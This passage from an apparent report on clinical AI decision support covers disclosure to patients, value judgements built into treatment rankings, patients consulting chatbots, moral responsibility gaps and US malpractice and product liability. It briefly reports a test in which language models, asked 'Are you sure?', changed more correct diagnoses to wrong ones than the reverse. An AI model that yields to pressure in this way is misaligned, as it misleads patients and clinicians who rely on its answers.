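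They also propose that doctors disclose AI's role when they used its output as a reason to choose, exclude or prioritise an option, or to decide how urgent the care was. Doctors would not need to discuss a spelling aid, but they would need to discuss a risk estimate that changed the recommended treatment. They would then explain what the system added, whether it changed the plan, which of its limitations matter in this case, and how a professional checked the result.

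This is a better rule than disclosing everything or nothing, but doctors may not know when software has influenced them. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach's group moved their estimates towards the software's figure, and a doctor who did the same might sincerely say that the software had only confirmed their view. It would be safer to disclose whenever the doctor saw a recommendation before deciding. Di Palma and colleagues based their proposal on 21 published sources, and nobody has yet tested it with patients.

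### Whose values rank the treatments?

Patients may have more reason to ask about a ranked list of treatments than about a suggested diagnosis. Whether someone has a disease is a question of fact, but the best treatment also depends on what the patient cares about, such as living longer, feeling well or staying out of hospital. Any ranking needs a criterion, and if a system ranks treatments by length of life, it prioritises living longer before the patient has said what matters to them. Doctor and patient may both miss this because the list may look like a medical finding.

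In an invented case, a 78-year-old man with advanced cancer can have either of two drugs. Patients like him live for an average of 12 months on drug A, including eight months with severe side effects, and nine months on drug B, including two months with severe side effects. A system that ranks treatments by survival puts drug A first.

Now let *w* be the value he places on a month with severe side effects, where a good month counts as 1. Drug A gives four good months and eight bad ones, and drug B gives seven good months and two bad ones:

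A = 4 + 8*w*, and B = 7 + 2*w*

| Value of a bad month (*w*) | Drug A | Drug B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | A |
| 0.8 | 10.4 | 8.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 7.6 | B |

Ranking by survival is the same as setting *w* to 1, so a month of severe side effects counts as much as a good one. Few patients would agree, but the ranking misleads only those who value a bad month at less than half a good one.

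Defenders of ranking can reply that the table already contains the remedy, because the system can ask the patient for *w* and rank the drugs accordingly. A doctor can also tell a language model in ordinary words that the man would rather feel well than live as long as possible. On this view, the problem is the fixed ranking, and a system that takes preferences as input might respect them better than a busy doctor who assumes that everyone wants to live longer.

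The reply works for this man if he knows his *w*, but many patients don't know theirs. Patients in the warfarin study by Kaner's group had to state much the same thing in a standard gamble, and they struggled with it. People often work out what they want by talking through what each option would mean. Software could instead predict their preferences from those of similar patients. Di Palma and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies in which many applications did this, while few helped patients think about their own priorities. They argue that a prediction must not replace what patients can say for themselves.

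One number also can't express everything he cares about. If his granddaughter is getting married in ten months, he might accept a lot of sickness for a better chance of being there. He would then need to know the chance of surviving ten months on each drug, which the averages don't show. He might also prefer neither drug, and a ranking of drugs would not include that option however well it reflected his preferences.

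The objection is therefore a reason not to show a ranking until someone has asked the patient what matters to him, but it doesn't rule out rankings altogether. It would help to show the consequences of each option separately, as in "12 months, eight of them with severe side effects", and to say what the ranking is based on. A doctor who recommends drug A without asking makes the same mistake, but the patient can ask the doctor why, whereas a system's ranking may repeat one value judgement for thousands of patients.

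### Patients who ask a language model first

Patients can also use AI to find options that suit their preferences. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had asked AI about their symptoms. One had a sudden toothache at night, and the AI mentioned that irrigation, or washing out the infected area, might bring relief. The next day the dentist, who didn't know the patient was afraid of having the tooth pulled, recommended extraction. The patient, who knew of the alternative only from the AI, asked whether they could try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed.

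*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a four-week diary study of 25 patients in China, is the most detailed record of patients using their own AI. Of 587 diary entries about seeking advice, 478 mentioned only language models, 80 mentioned both a model and a clinician, and 29 mentioned only a clinician. These proportions are a poor guide to patients in general, because the researchers recruited people who already used language models, introduced them to more, and paid them for each entry. The participants were also young, averaging 25 years old. The diaries do, however, show what patients bring to a visit.

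Eighteen of the 25 patients said that a model had helped them describe their symptoms clearly. Others brought test results, or questions they had prepared with a model's help, such as what material a dental crown would be made of. One patient asked about a hormone test that was not part of her usual follow-up. This kind of preparation suits hospitals where consultations last only a few minutes.

Patients' use of AI can also affect the medical history itself. A woman with an ear infection learned its typical symptoms from an AI model and concluded that she had it. When the doctor asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound, she said yes, and a second examination confirmed the infection. But a patient who has read a list of typical symptoms may remember vague sensations as matching it. The doctor then hears a textbook description and can't tell how much of it came from the model.

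After the visit, patients used models to turn brief instructions into everyday steps, and sometimes to reconsider the plan. One patient, whose doctor had recommended a course of light and ozone therapy, asked a model about it and then decided to have only one round that month, which the doctor later accepted. Another put off an operation that her doctor wanted to schedule that day, to discuss it with the model and her family. Cao and colleagues did not correct the models' answers, and the benefits they describe are mostly the patients' own impressions.

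### Silence on both sides

Many patients who use AI don't tell their doctor, who then can't correct any mistakes it made. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) reports a Polish survey of 1,044 adults, 519 of whom said they had used AI before a medical visit. Of those 519, 428 (82.5%) said they had not told the doctor. Some of the 428 may not have seen a doctor at all, because the survey didn't check that the visit took place, and some respondents had given up a visit after the AI's answer suggested they didn't need one. The researchers recruited mainly through Instagram, so keen users of AI were probably overrepresented. Still, *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* reports a similar result from a smaller survey, where 90 of 115 respondents had not discussed AI information with a health professional.

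Wójcik and colleagues asked people why they had not told a doctor about using AI. Among the 235 who had also never skipped a visit because of AI, 86% feared a negative reaction and 75% did not want to undermine the doctor's authority. For the same reason, several of the people Ding and Wang interviewed presented the AI's suggestions as their own thoughts. Doctors may also hide their use of AI because they expect patients to think less of them.

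The patients' fear may be exaggerated. Patients in the Chinese interviews who told their doctors generally got fuller explanations. In the rare-disease survey, 14 respondents described the professional as supportive and nine as sceptical. But patients probably tell the doctors they expect to be sympathetic, so other doctors might react worse. Doctors are divided. In *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, a survey of 393 physicians, 40.5% agreed that patients' AI tools have a positive influence on the relationship and 29.2% disagreed. About a third did not consider the tools' health information reliable.

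When patients do speak up, the doctor has to fit general information to a particular person. One woman in the diary study had learned many possible causes of dizziness from a model but couldn't tell which applied to her. Her doctor explained that she was weak after surgery and that her blood pressure dropped when she stood up, and told her to sit for three minutes before standing. Other requests are harder to deal with. Psychiatrists in the South Korean study *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* described patients who asked for particular drugs because a chatbot had recommended them, or who compared the therapist's replies with the chatbot's, but also patients whose summaries of their chatbot conversations saved time. The diary study and the Polish and Chinese surveys did not measure how much time doctors spend explaining and correcting, so it's unclear whether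 prepared patients save time overall.

### Agreement, disagreement and trust

Patients often check the doctor's opinion against the model's, and those who find that the two agree usually trust the doctor more. In a survey of 546 people by Ding and Wang, those who reported more agreement between AI and their doctors trusted doctors more (a correlation of 0.44). The survey can't show that agreement caused the trust, since people who already trust their doctors may be more likely to see agreement. Respondents may also have consulted AI and their doctors about different problems.

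Agreement between the doctor and the patient's language model is also weaker evidence if the doctor has consulted a model too, because the patient may count two opinions when the second largely repeats the first. This is another reason for doctors and patients to tell each other when they have used AI. Patients also can't get an independent check by questioning the model further. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten language models in which the models, when asked "Are you sure?", changed more right diagnoses to wrong ones than wrong diagnoses to right ones.

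When a patient's AI and doctor disagree, the patient usually sides with the doctor. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, patients trusted the chatbot less when it conflicted with their physician's explanation. Most of the people Ding and Wang interviewed treated small differences as a reason to ask questions or see another doctor. The South Korean psychiatrists, however, reported that disagreement sometimes damaged patients' trust and their willingness to keep to treatment. Psychiatry may be more vulnerable because often no scan or blood test can settle the disagreement.

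In one of the Chinese interviews, a patient had a radiating pain that an AI had suggested could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, the examination found nothing wrong with the breast, and the patient trusted the first doctor less afterwards. That loss of trust was reasonable if the first doctor had overlooked an obvious possibility. But shingles can hurt before any rash appears, and until it does, checking for other causes may be good practice. The patient was also judging the first doctor's advice after learning how the case had turned out.

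## Who is morally responsible for a decision made with a system?

Moral responsibility for a decision depends more on what people knew and could do at the time than on the outcome, though it is easy to judge by the outcome, as the patient with the suspected shingles did. A decision-support system complicates both what people know and what they can do.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes an invented case that raises most of the difficulties. A 75-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a clot in one of the small arteries of the lung. Blood thinners would stop the clot from growing, but they could cause a dangerous bleed because the patient has bled from the gut before and has chronic kidney disease. Guidelines leave the choice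 to the doctor. A decision-support system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather withhold them and watch the patient closely.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose that Parker gives way and prescribes the full dose, and the patient bleeds to death. "Who was responsible?" could then mean four things.

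Asking who is responsible for the death could mean asking what *caused* it. The causes include the prescription, PE-TER's recommendation, the developers' choice of data and the drug itself, and something can be a cause without being at fault. It could mean asking who is *to blame*, that is, who did something wrong without a good excuse. It could mean asking who must *give an account*. Parker owes the family an explanation whether or not she made a mistake. Or it could mean asking who had a *duty to prevent* the harm, for example by checking, before the hospital installed PE-TER, that it worked for patients who bleed easily.

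The answers can differ. Parker may have to explain a death for which she is not to blame. A developer who concealed poor results in patients with a history of bleeding would be to blame despite never having met this patient. A hospital that never tested the system has neglected a duty even if, by luck, nobody is harmed.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The first is control, which means that the person could have acted differently and that doing so would have made a difference. The second is knowledge, which means that the person knew, or should have known, that the act was wrong or likely to do harm. Not all ignorance is an excuse. For example, a doctor who never opened the patient's notes can't defend herself by saying she didn't know about an earlier bleed recorded there.

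An opaque system weakens both conditions. Parker sees the words "full dose" but can't see whether PE-TER gave any weight to the earlier bleed, so she doesn't know whether it has allowed for the main danger. Its developers may know how often it errs, but not what it will recommend for this patient or why. Bleher and Braun (2022) note in *Diffused responsibility* that even the people who build such systems struggle to explain how the variables combine to produce a result.

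Parker still has control in the simple sense that she can prescribe something else. But if she can't tell good advice from bad, she can't refuse a recommendation *because* it is wrong. She still meets both conditions at least partly, since she knows about the earlier bleed and knows that blood thinners cause bleeding and that systems make mistakes.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has five steps:

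1. The maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they can control it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what a learning machine will do.
3. So neither of them is responsible for harm that results from its unpredictable behaviour.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

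Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with the gap.

The first step fits ordinary machines well. If a driver has had a car serviced on time and its brakes fail without warning, we don't blame the driver for the crash. Few people dispute the fourth step. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, for example, adopts the physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino's view that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and concludes that AI does none of these.

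The move from the second step to the third is weaker for a system that only gives advice. Parker doesn't have to predict what PE-TER will recommend, because she reads the recommendation before anything happens to the patient. But she can't tell whether it is right. Any gap in her case comes mainly from missing knowledge, whereas a system that acts without a clinician also takes away control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* states the argument as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible. On that reading, decision support leaves a smaller gap than automation does.

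One reply is that clinicians and developers knowingly took on the risk. A hospital that installs a system with a 10% error rate knows that errors will come, even if nobody could have predicted this particular one. Bleher and Braun cite the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He points out that we hold owners responsible for the damage their pets do, even when they had no direct control over the animal and couldn't have foreseen the harm. The first step of the argument is therefore too strict, since people can be responsible for behaviour they couldn't predict.

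But knowingly taking a risk is wrong only if the risk is unreasonable. If the developers tested PE-TER well and Parker used it properly, the death may be nobody's fault, just as when a patient dies of a rare reaction to a correctly prescribed drug. The dog owner who pays for a broken vase may have done nothing wrong either. So the reply doesn't show that someone is to blame for every harm, but defenders of the gap still have to explain why a blameless death is more troubling when software contributed to it than when a drug did. The reply also depends on people having had a choice. A junior doctor whose hospital requires her to use PE-TER has accepted much less of the risk than the managers who bought it.

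Another reply is that people can share responsibility. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, give the example of an operation, for which surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses are all responsible because it can't succeed unless each does their part properly. This helps against the gap argument, which considers the maker and the operator separately. Suppose PE-TER's developers knew that their data included few patients with a history of bleeding, and the hospital knew that it treats many of them. Neither could have foreseen the death alone, but together they had enough information to foresee it. Whether they are to blame then depends on whether the developers should have told the hospital, or the hospital should have asked.

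Another reply is to assign duties in advance. If one person must test PE-TER on patients who bleed easily, and another must suspend it if bleeding becomes more common, then after a death we can ask whether each of them did so, even if nobody predicted the error. This seems the most useful of the replies, because the duties that make people answerable for a harm can also prevent it. However, a duty is only fair if the person can carry it out. If a hospital required clinicians to verify every recommendation but gave Parker neither the time nor the information to do so, its policy would assign blame without making anyone safer.

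### Too many candidates, or only one

Bleher and Braun think the usual difficulty is that there are too many people who might be responsible. Their example is a "digital tumour board". At an ordinary tumour board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment. In the digital version, a neural network scores each option, such as radiation or surgery, and lists similar earlier patients. Its developers trained it on physicians' past decisions.

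If the network's advice harms a patient, those who might be responsible include the treating physician, the head of the department, the hospital, the developers, the company that sells the software and even the people whose data went into it. Responsibility is *diffused* when several of them could plausibly be responsible and no rule or custom settles which. The term comes from social psychology, where it helps to explain the *bystander effect*, in which each witness to an emergency leaves it to the others to help. Bleher and Braun argue that a responsibility gap follows when an organisation manages diffusion badly, so the gap is avoidable. They also see diffusion as an opportunity, because it gives people a reason to reconsider old arrangements and perhaps find fairer ones.

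This account describes a hospital better than Matthias's picture of one maker and one operator. But the list of people who might be responsible gets much shorter once we specify the kind of responsibility. Patients whose records helped train the network are among the causes of its advice, but they had no control over it and no duty to check it. The account explains how responsibility gets lost between people who have some. It is less helpful when everyone on the list behaved well, which can happen however long the list is.

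People can also be too quick to blame one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents involving automated machines, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the people inside. In Elish's account, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

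In a case from the BMJ (2026), an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer then goes untreated and the doctor may be legally liable. The doctor has to answer for either choice, while the tool's developer takes no part in the consultation.

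Elish's claim is about who gets blamed in practice. Blaming someone is unjust only if they don't meet the conditions for blame, and clinicians often partly meet them. The endocrinologist has examined the patient and can order a biopsy or repeat the scan. A radiologist who has seconds to confirm each of several hundred results has much less control, even though each is officially the decision-maker.

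### Whom clinicians and patients hold responsible

Drogt and colleagues asked their 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 heart patients who would be responsible for a decision made with the system for ruling out coronary artery disease. Most of them, ten cardiologists and 11 patients, thought the health professional should remain fully responsible. Four patients would have held the doctor responsible for how they used and interpreted the result, and the developer responsible for the algorithm. One patient held the developer fully responsible, and another named the system itself. Seven patients thought they also shared responsibility, because the doctor depends on them for accurate information. Three held the doctor responsible for the system's mistakes but themselves responsible for the final decision.

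Some of the cardiologists were uneasy about taking full responsibility for a system that is neither transparent nor perfectly accurate. One believed that the cardiologist is generally responsible, except under strict directives that dictate what to do above and below a certain score. In line with the control condition, this cardiologist thought such rules would put the doctor in a "straitjacket" and the doctor would then no longer be responsible.

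Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 German physicians who care for kidney-transplant patients and had tried a system that predicts whether a transplant will fail (*Nothing works without the doctor*). The physicians placed responsibility with the attending physician and connected it with the relationship between doctor and patient. They accepted responsibility for using the system's advice, although it had not made their predictions more accurate.

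Other studies have found more worry about who would answer for errors. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys, in which 132 of 275 respondents were concerned about a lack of accountability when AI contributes to a misdiagnosis. The share ranged from 12% to 85% across the surveys, so the combined figure means little. In one of two British surveys, 77% of respondents were familiar with AI and 19% raised the concern; in the other, 28% were familiar and 85% raised it. Familiarity may reduce the worry, but two surveys are too few to establish that.

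Researchers can also influence what interviews find. Yüksel Elgin and Elgin (2024), in *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation*, interviewed 23 health professionals in Turkey and reported five themes they had chosen beforehand, including shifting roles and responsibilities. The study therefore shows what people say about shifting responsibility when asked, but not whether they would have raised it themselves. The participants in the Dutch interviews had only heard a description of the system and were not discussing a real case of harm.

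Even a large and representative survey could not establish who is morally responsible, because most people could be mistaken about it. Respondents may also name the doctor either because the doctor does make the decision or because the doctor is the only person involved whom they meet, as Elish's account would predict.

Interviews are better evidence about the conditions for blame, since clinicians can report whether they have the time, information and freedom to reject a recommendation. Interviews also reveal expectations that can create duties. Nine of the Dutch patients and five of the cardiologists wanted a professional to check the system's result and be able to overrule it. A doctor who lets patients believe this happens has taken on a duty to do it.

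### When the doctor and the system disagree

Doctors who have a duty to check a system's conclusions need to know what to do when they disagree with it. Kempt and Nagel start from how doctors treat second opinions. When a colleague of equal standing disagrees, the doctor in charge must justify dismissing the colleague's opinion. The two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence. The doctor must also justify dismissing a system's conclusion, but she can't resolve the disagreement through discussion, because the system has no medical reasons to offer and doesn't respond to hers.

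They compare this to the case of a doctor whose colleague gives a different diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. They argue that the doctor may not simply adopt the diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. The comparison is only partly convincing. It shows that the dead colleague can't share responsibility, but the doctor could still find the opinion persuasive, adopt it and answer for it alone.

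Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". A doctor can go ahead if the system's diagnosis agrees with hers, but must ask another physician if it contradicts hers. Responsibility then always rests with people who can explain themselves, and hospitals save a second doctor's time whenever the system agrees. Kempt and Nagel wrote before language models were common in clinics. A language model can give reasons and reply to objections, but not reliably enough to be the kind of colleague they had in mind.

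Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment and apply it to the patient with the lung clot. Parker would have to call a colleague, which takes time, and treatment for a lung clot works only if it is prompt. The colleague might recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and Parker would then disagree with both the colleague and PE-TER. Even if the two doctors agreed, they would still disagree with PE-TER. The objection about time is weaker here than in an emergency, because the patient is stable, the clot is small, and a telephone call may take only minutes.

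Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that a doctor needs a justification for following a system as much as for departing from it. Doctor and system can agree and both be wrong, and nobody would check again under a rule that requires another consultation only when they disagree. The rule also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing, so a tired doctor might drop a sound objection to avoid the consultation. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a summary of their paper, Kempt and Nagel (2021) foresee a related abuse, in which the doctor looks at the system's diagnosis first and then works out one to match. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

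A calculation with invented figures shows when the rule would improve accuracy. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each with one right answer. The doctor answers 800 correctly, and the second doctor would also answer 800 correctly. Assume that the doctors and the system make mistakes independently of each other.

| Policy | Right answers if the system is right 90% of the time | Right answers if the system is right 98% of the time |
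|---|---|---|
| Always keep the doctor's answer | 800 | 800 |
| Always follow the system | 900 | 980 |
| When they disagree, let a second doctor decide | 928 | 954 |

With the weaker system, doctor and system disagree 260 times, and letting the second doctor decide those cases produces 28 more right answers than following the system would. With the better system, it produces 26 fewer. Following the system becomes the better choice once the system is right about 94% of the time. In practice, doctors with similar training make similar mistakes, so the second opinion would be less useful than it is in this example.

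The same figures help show when a doctor may overrule a system more accurate than she is. In the 260 disagreements with the weaker system, the doctor is right 80 times and the system 180 times. If she has nothing else to go on, she should follow the system. But suppose she knows a fact that the system did not take into account, and such facts turn up three times as often when she is right as when the system is right. The odds that she is right then change from 80:180 to 240:180, and she should overrule it. With the better system, the odds start at 16:196, so such facts would have to turn up more than 12 times as often when she is right. A doctor therefore needs stronger reasons to overrule a better system, but overruling can still be justified unless the system is perfect.

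Parker may well have such a reason. PE-TER can adjust its advice for a high risk of bleeding, but in Pozzi and colleagues' account it compares the patient with others who were stable and "overall healthy". This patient has had a bleed and has kidney disease. If Parker knew which patients PE-TER had used for comparison, she could overrule it and justify that decision to a colleague, the family and herself.

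A hunch is a weaker justification for overruling the system. Two of the Dutch cardiologists and three of the patients thought doctors should be free to do so on intuition. Experienced doctors do notice things they can't put into words, but few know how often their hunches are right. Drogt and colleagues add that an intuition may rest on an old bias, such as a mistaken idea of how heart disease presents in women.

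Official guidance offers Parker little help. Pozzi and colleagues cite documents from the World Health Organization, the European Union and the American Medical Association (AMA), all of which require that a human be able to override the system. They object that this guidance leaves open when a human should do so. They also object to treating following and overruling the system as the only choices. PE-TER's recommendation might lead Parker to reconsider and prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which was neither her plan nor the system's. This is an advantage of having advice, and the critical-care physicians in the sepsis experiment did much the same when they adjusted a dose. But Parker would have to justify the short course on the evidence, like any other treatment, because being a compromise doesn't make it right.

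### Should accuracy decide who decides?

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 commentary in which the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that most treatment decisions have no single right answer. This report has so far mostly assumed that there is one. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. But treatment involves choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied, while real patients often have several diseases, difficult circumstances or goals that the trial didn't measure. Good medicine therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone has to take responsibility for that.

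They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision. They add that this requires the clinician to still reason about the decision and have a stake in its outcome.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors take nearly the opposite view in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They argue that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at several mental tasks in medicine, and that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct its errors makes care worse. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that doctors who correct a system that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors of their own. If all errors are equally serious, a doctor who catches the system's one error in 1,000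 cases but wrongly overrules two correct recommendations does more harm than good.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay's evidence includes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combining humans with AI improved results where humans had been better than AI, but did worse than AI alone where AI had been better. The physicians in NOHARM, who scored below many AI systems even with help, fit this pattern. But the essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called its main claim unproven in real care. Two of its authors also have a financial interest in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs a virtual-care company and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

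The essay also lists prescribing treatment that agrees with guidelines among the tasks AI does well. Parsons and Rodman's argument is about patients for whom the guideline is wrong, so a high score for agreeing with guidelines doesn't refute it. A system that departed from a guideline for a good reason might even score lower.

But their argument doesn't support all their conclusions. Software can at least partly weigh a patient's circumstances if someone enters them. The risk of a fatal bleed falls first on the patient with the clot, and the three Dutch patients who claimed the final decision would agree. Parker can recommend taking that risk and be held responsible for her recommendation, but it isn't her place to accept the risk for the patient.

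The claim about outcomes is stronger, because software can't apologise to a family or owe it an explanation. Someone has to, but it doesn't have to be the person at the bedside. A hospital could answer for a system it had chosen, as it does for its other equipment. *The Guessing Machine* goes further and argues that accountability doesn't require someone to punish, as long as there is a process to find errors, analyse them and rebuild. Such a process would help prevent the next death, though a grieving family may reasonably want a person to talk to as well.

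Parsons and Rodman also believe that a clinician who must answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". This is probably true, but they offer no evidence that the clinician weighs them better. An endocrinologist who fears blame for a missed cancer may order a biopsy that the patient doesn't need.

Which side is right depends on whether people have already agreed on the goal. In one trial that Emanuel's side cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. The target was clear and measurable, so accuracy is a good reason to let the software set the dose. Somebody is still responsible for choosing the target and the software, but a doctor who insisted on approving every change would be responsible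 for the delay.

For the patient with the lung clot, no such target exists until someone has asked how much a serious bleed would matter compared with a larger clot. Parsons and Rodman have the better argument here, provided that Parker actually considers the question. If she signs a hundred recommendations a day without time to think about any of them, she fails their test of ownership, and her signature is mainly a way for the hospital to know whom to blame.

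## Who is legally liable when a decision made with a system causes harm?

A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI system may do badly in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, describes experiments in which mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer if software had found it. Legal scholars had earlier concluded from their reading of US law that the main danger was in following unusual advice, because a doctor who gives the usual treatment is safe whatever the software advises. The scholars were analysing legal rules, while the experiments measured how people without legal training react to a story.

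### What a patient has to prove

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor usually has to prove *negligence*. The patient, or plaintiff, must show that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the patient was injured, and that the breach caused the injury. Each of these must be shown to be more likely than not. Without an injury the claim fails, even if the doctor was careless and so morally to blame.

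Suppose the family of the man with the lung clot sues Dr Parker, who gave him the full dose of blood thinners that PE-TER recommended. She clearly owed him a duty, and he died, so the dispute would be about breach and causation. Imagine that 4 in 100 patients like him have a fatal bleed without the drug and 6 in 100 have one with it. The drug would account for two of every six fatal bleeds among treated patients. On these figures he would probably have died anyway, so without other evidence that the drug was responsible, the family could lose even if Parker had been careless.

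Whether Parker breached her duty depends on the standard of care, the legal measure of what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. Courts traditionally relied on custom, with expert witnesses telling the jury what doctors in the same specialty normally do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US courts consult, adopted a stricter wording. According to Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the standard is now the care that similar providers regard as competent, and custom may fall short of it: "It should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care." The summary isn't binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it. Many states also protect doctors who follow the practice of a respectable minority of their profession.

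### Eight cases

In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out how these rules would apply to a doctor who uses AI. In their example, a system recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. They considered eight cases, which differ in whether the system recommends the usual dose or a much higher one, whether the recommended dose is right for her, and whether the doctor follows the recommendation or gives the other dose.

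| Recommended dose | Right for this patient? | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Yes | No harm | Harm, and the doctor is liable |
| Usual | No | Harm, but no liability | No harm |
| Unusual | Yes | No harm | Harm, but no liability |
| Unusual | No | Harm, and the doctor is liable | No harm |

Four of the cases end in harm, and the doctor is liable in the two where she gave the unusual dose. The advice doesn't affect her liability, because the standard of care is the usual dose with or without it.

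This gives doctors a reason to ignore good advice. Suppose a system recommends the unusual dose for 100 women and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who follows it every time harms 20 patients and could lose a lawsuit over each, while one who always gives the usual dose harms 80 but is legally safe. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, quotes the scholars' conclusion that the legally safest use of AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". They thought limiting AI to this role would waste much of what it could offer, since a system that outperforms doctors must sometimes disagree with them.

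The table assumes that there is one usual treatment and everyone knows it. Parker had no usual treatment to follow, because the guidelines left the choice to her. Both the full dose and close observation would probably meet the standard, so a court would look at how she decided, for example whether she had read about the earlier bleed.

The table also suits treatment better than diagnosis, because a missed brain bleed can't be judged by whether the radiologist followed custom. The question is whether a competent radiologist could have missed that bleed, and a software warning may affect the answer.

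### If using AI becomes usual practice

Two results in the table could change as AI becomes an accepted part of care. A doctor who followed incorrect advice to give the unusual dose could escape liability by arguing that competent doctors rely on such systems. A doctor who rejected correct advice to give the unusual dose, and gave the usual one, could become liable for ignoring it. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected the first change well before the second. One reason is that the respectable-minority rule would, for some time, protect doctors who kept to the older practice.

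The Law Institute's new wording might shorten that time. If competent doctors agreed that a certain scan needs a second check by software, a radiologist could no longer defend skipping the check by saying that most hospitals skip it. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, a policy brief on their review of court cases, write that failing to adopt a tool could itself come to be seen as harmful.

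The standard of care will probably change field by field. In focus groups that Gerke's team held with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union, participants did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected that to change (Medical Economics, 2025). Surgeons are not the heaviest users of decision-support systems, and radiologists might have answered differently.

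Even then, following the system would not be enough. No court would excuse a doctor who gave a pregnant woman thalidomide, which is known to cause birth defects, because a program recommended it for mild nausea. The standard of care would have to cover whether and how to use the software, including how much a doctor should check. Other legal scholars fear that a duty to follow AI would eventually leave doctors unable to tell when it is wrong. The evidence for such a loss of skill is still thin, as the Polish colonoscopy study showed.

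### Suing the developer or the hospital

A patient can also sue the company that made the software, either for negligence or under *product liability*, the law on defective products. A product can be defective in three ways. It may depart from its design, as a corrupted copy of a program does. The design itself may be unsafe, as when developers train a model on too narrow a group of patients. Or the maker may fail to warn users of a danger, such as poor results in patients who bleed easily.

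In principle, the maker of a defective product is liable even if it took every possible care. Patients can seldom use this rule against a software company. Courts have been reluctant to treat stand-alone software as a product, particularly when it only gives advice, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, an overview by a law firm. They usually reason that software isn't a tangible object and that a physician makes the final decision. Software built into a device, such as an infusion pump, is easier to regard as a product. Most states also require the patient to show that the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design, which is difficult when nobody can tell which part of a neural network produced the error.

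A failure-to-warn claim faces a further obstacle. Under the *learned intermediary* rule, which courts developed for prescription drugs, a maker can meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. Courts reason that the physician knows the patient and can weigh the risk. If PE-TER's developer had told Parker that the system was unreliable for patients with an earlier bleed, the developer might have met this duty even though the patient never heard the warning.

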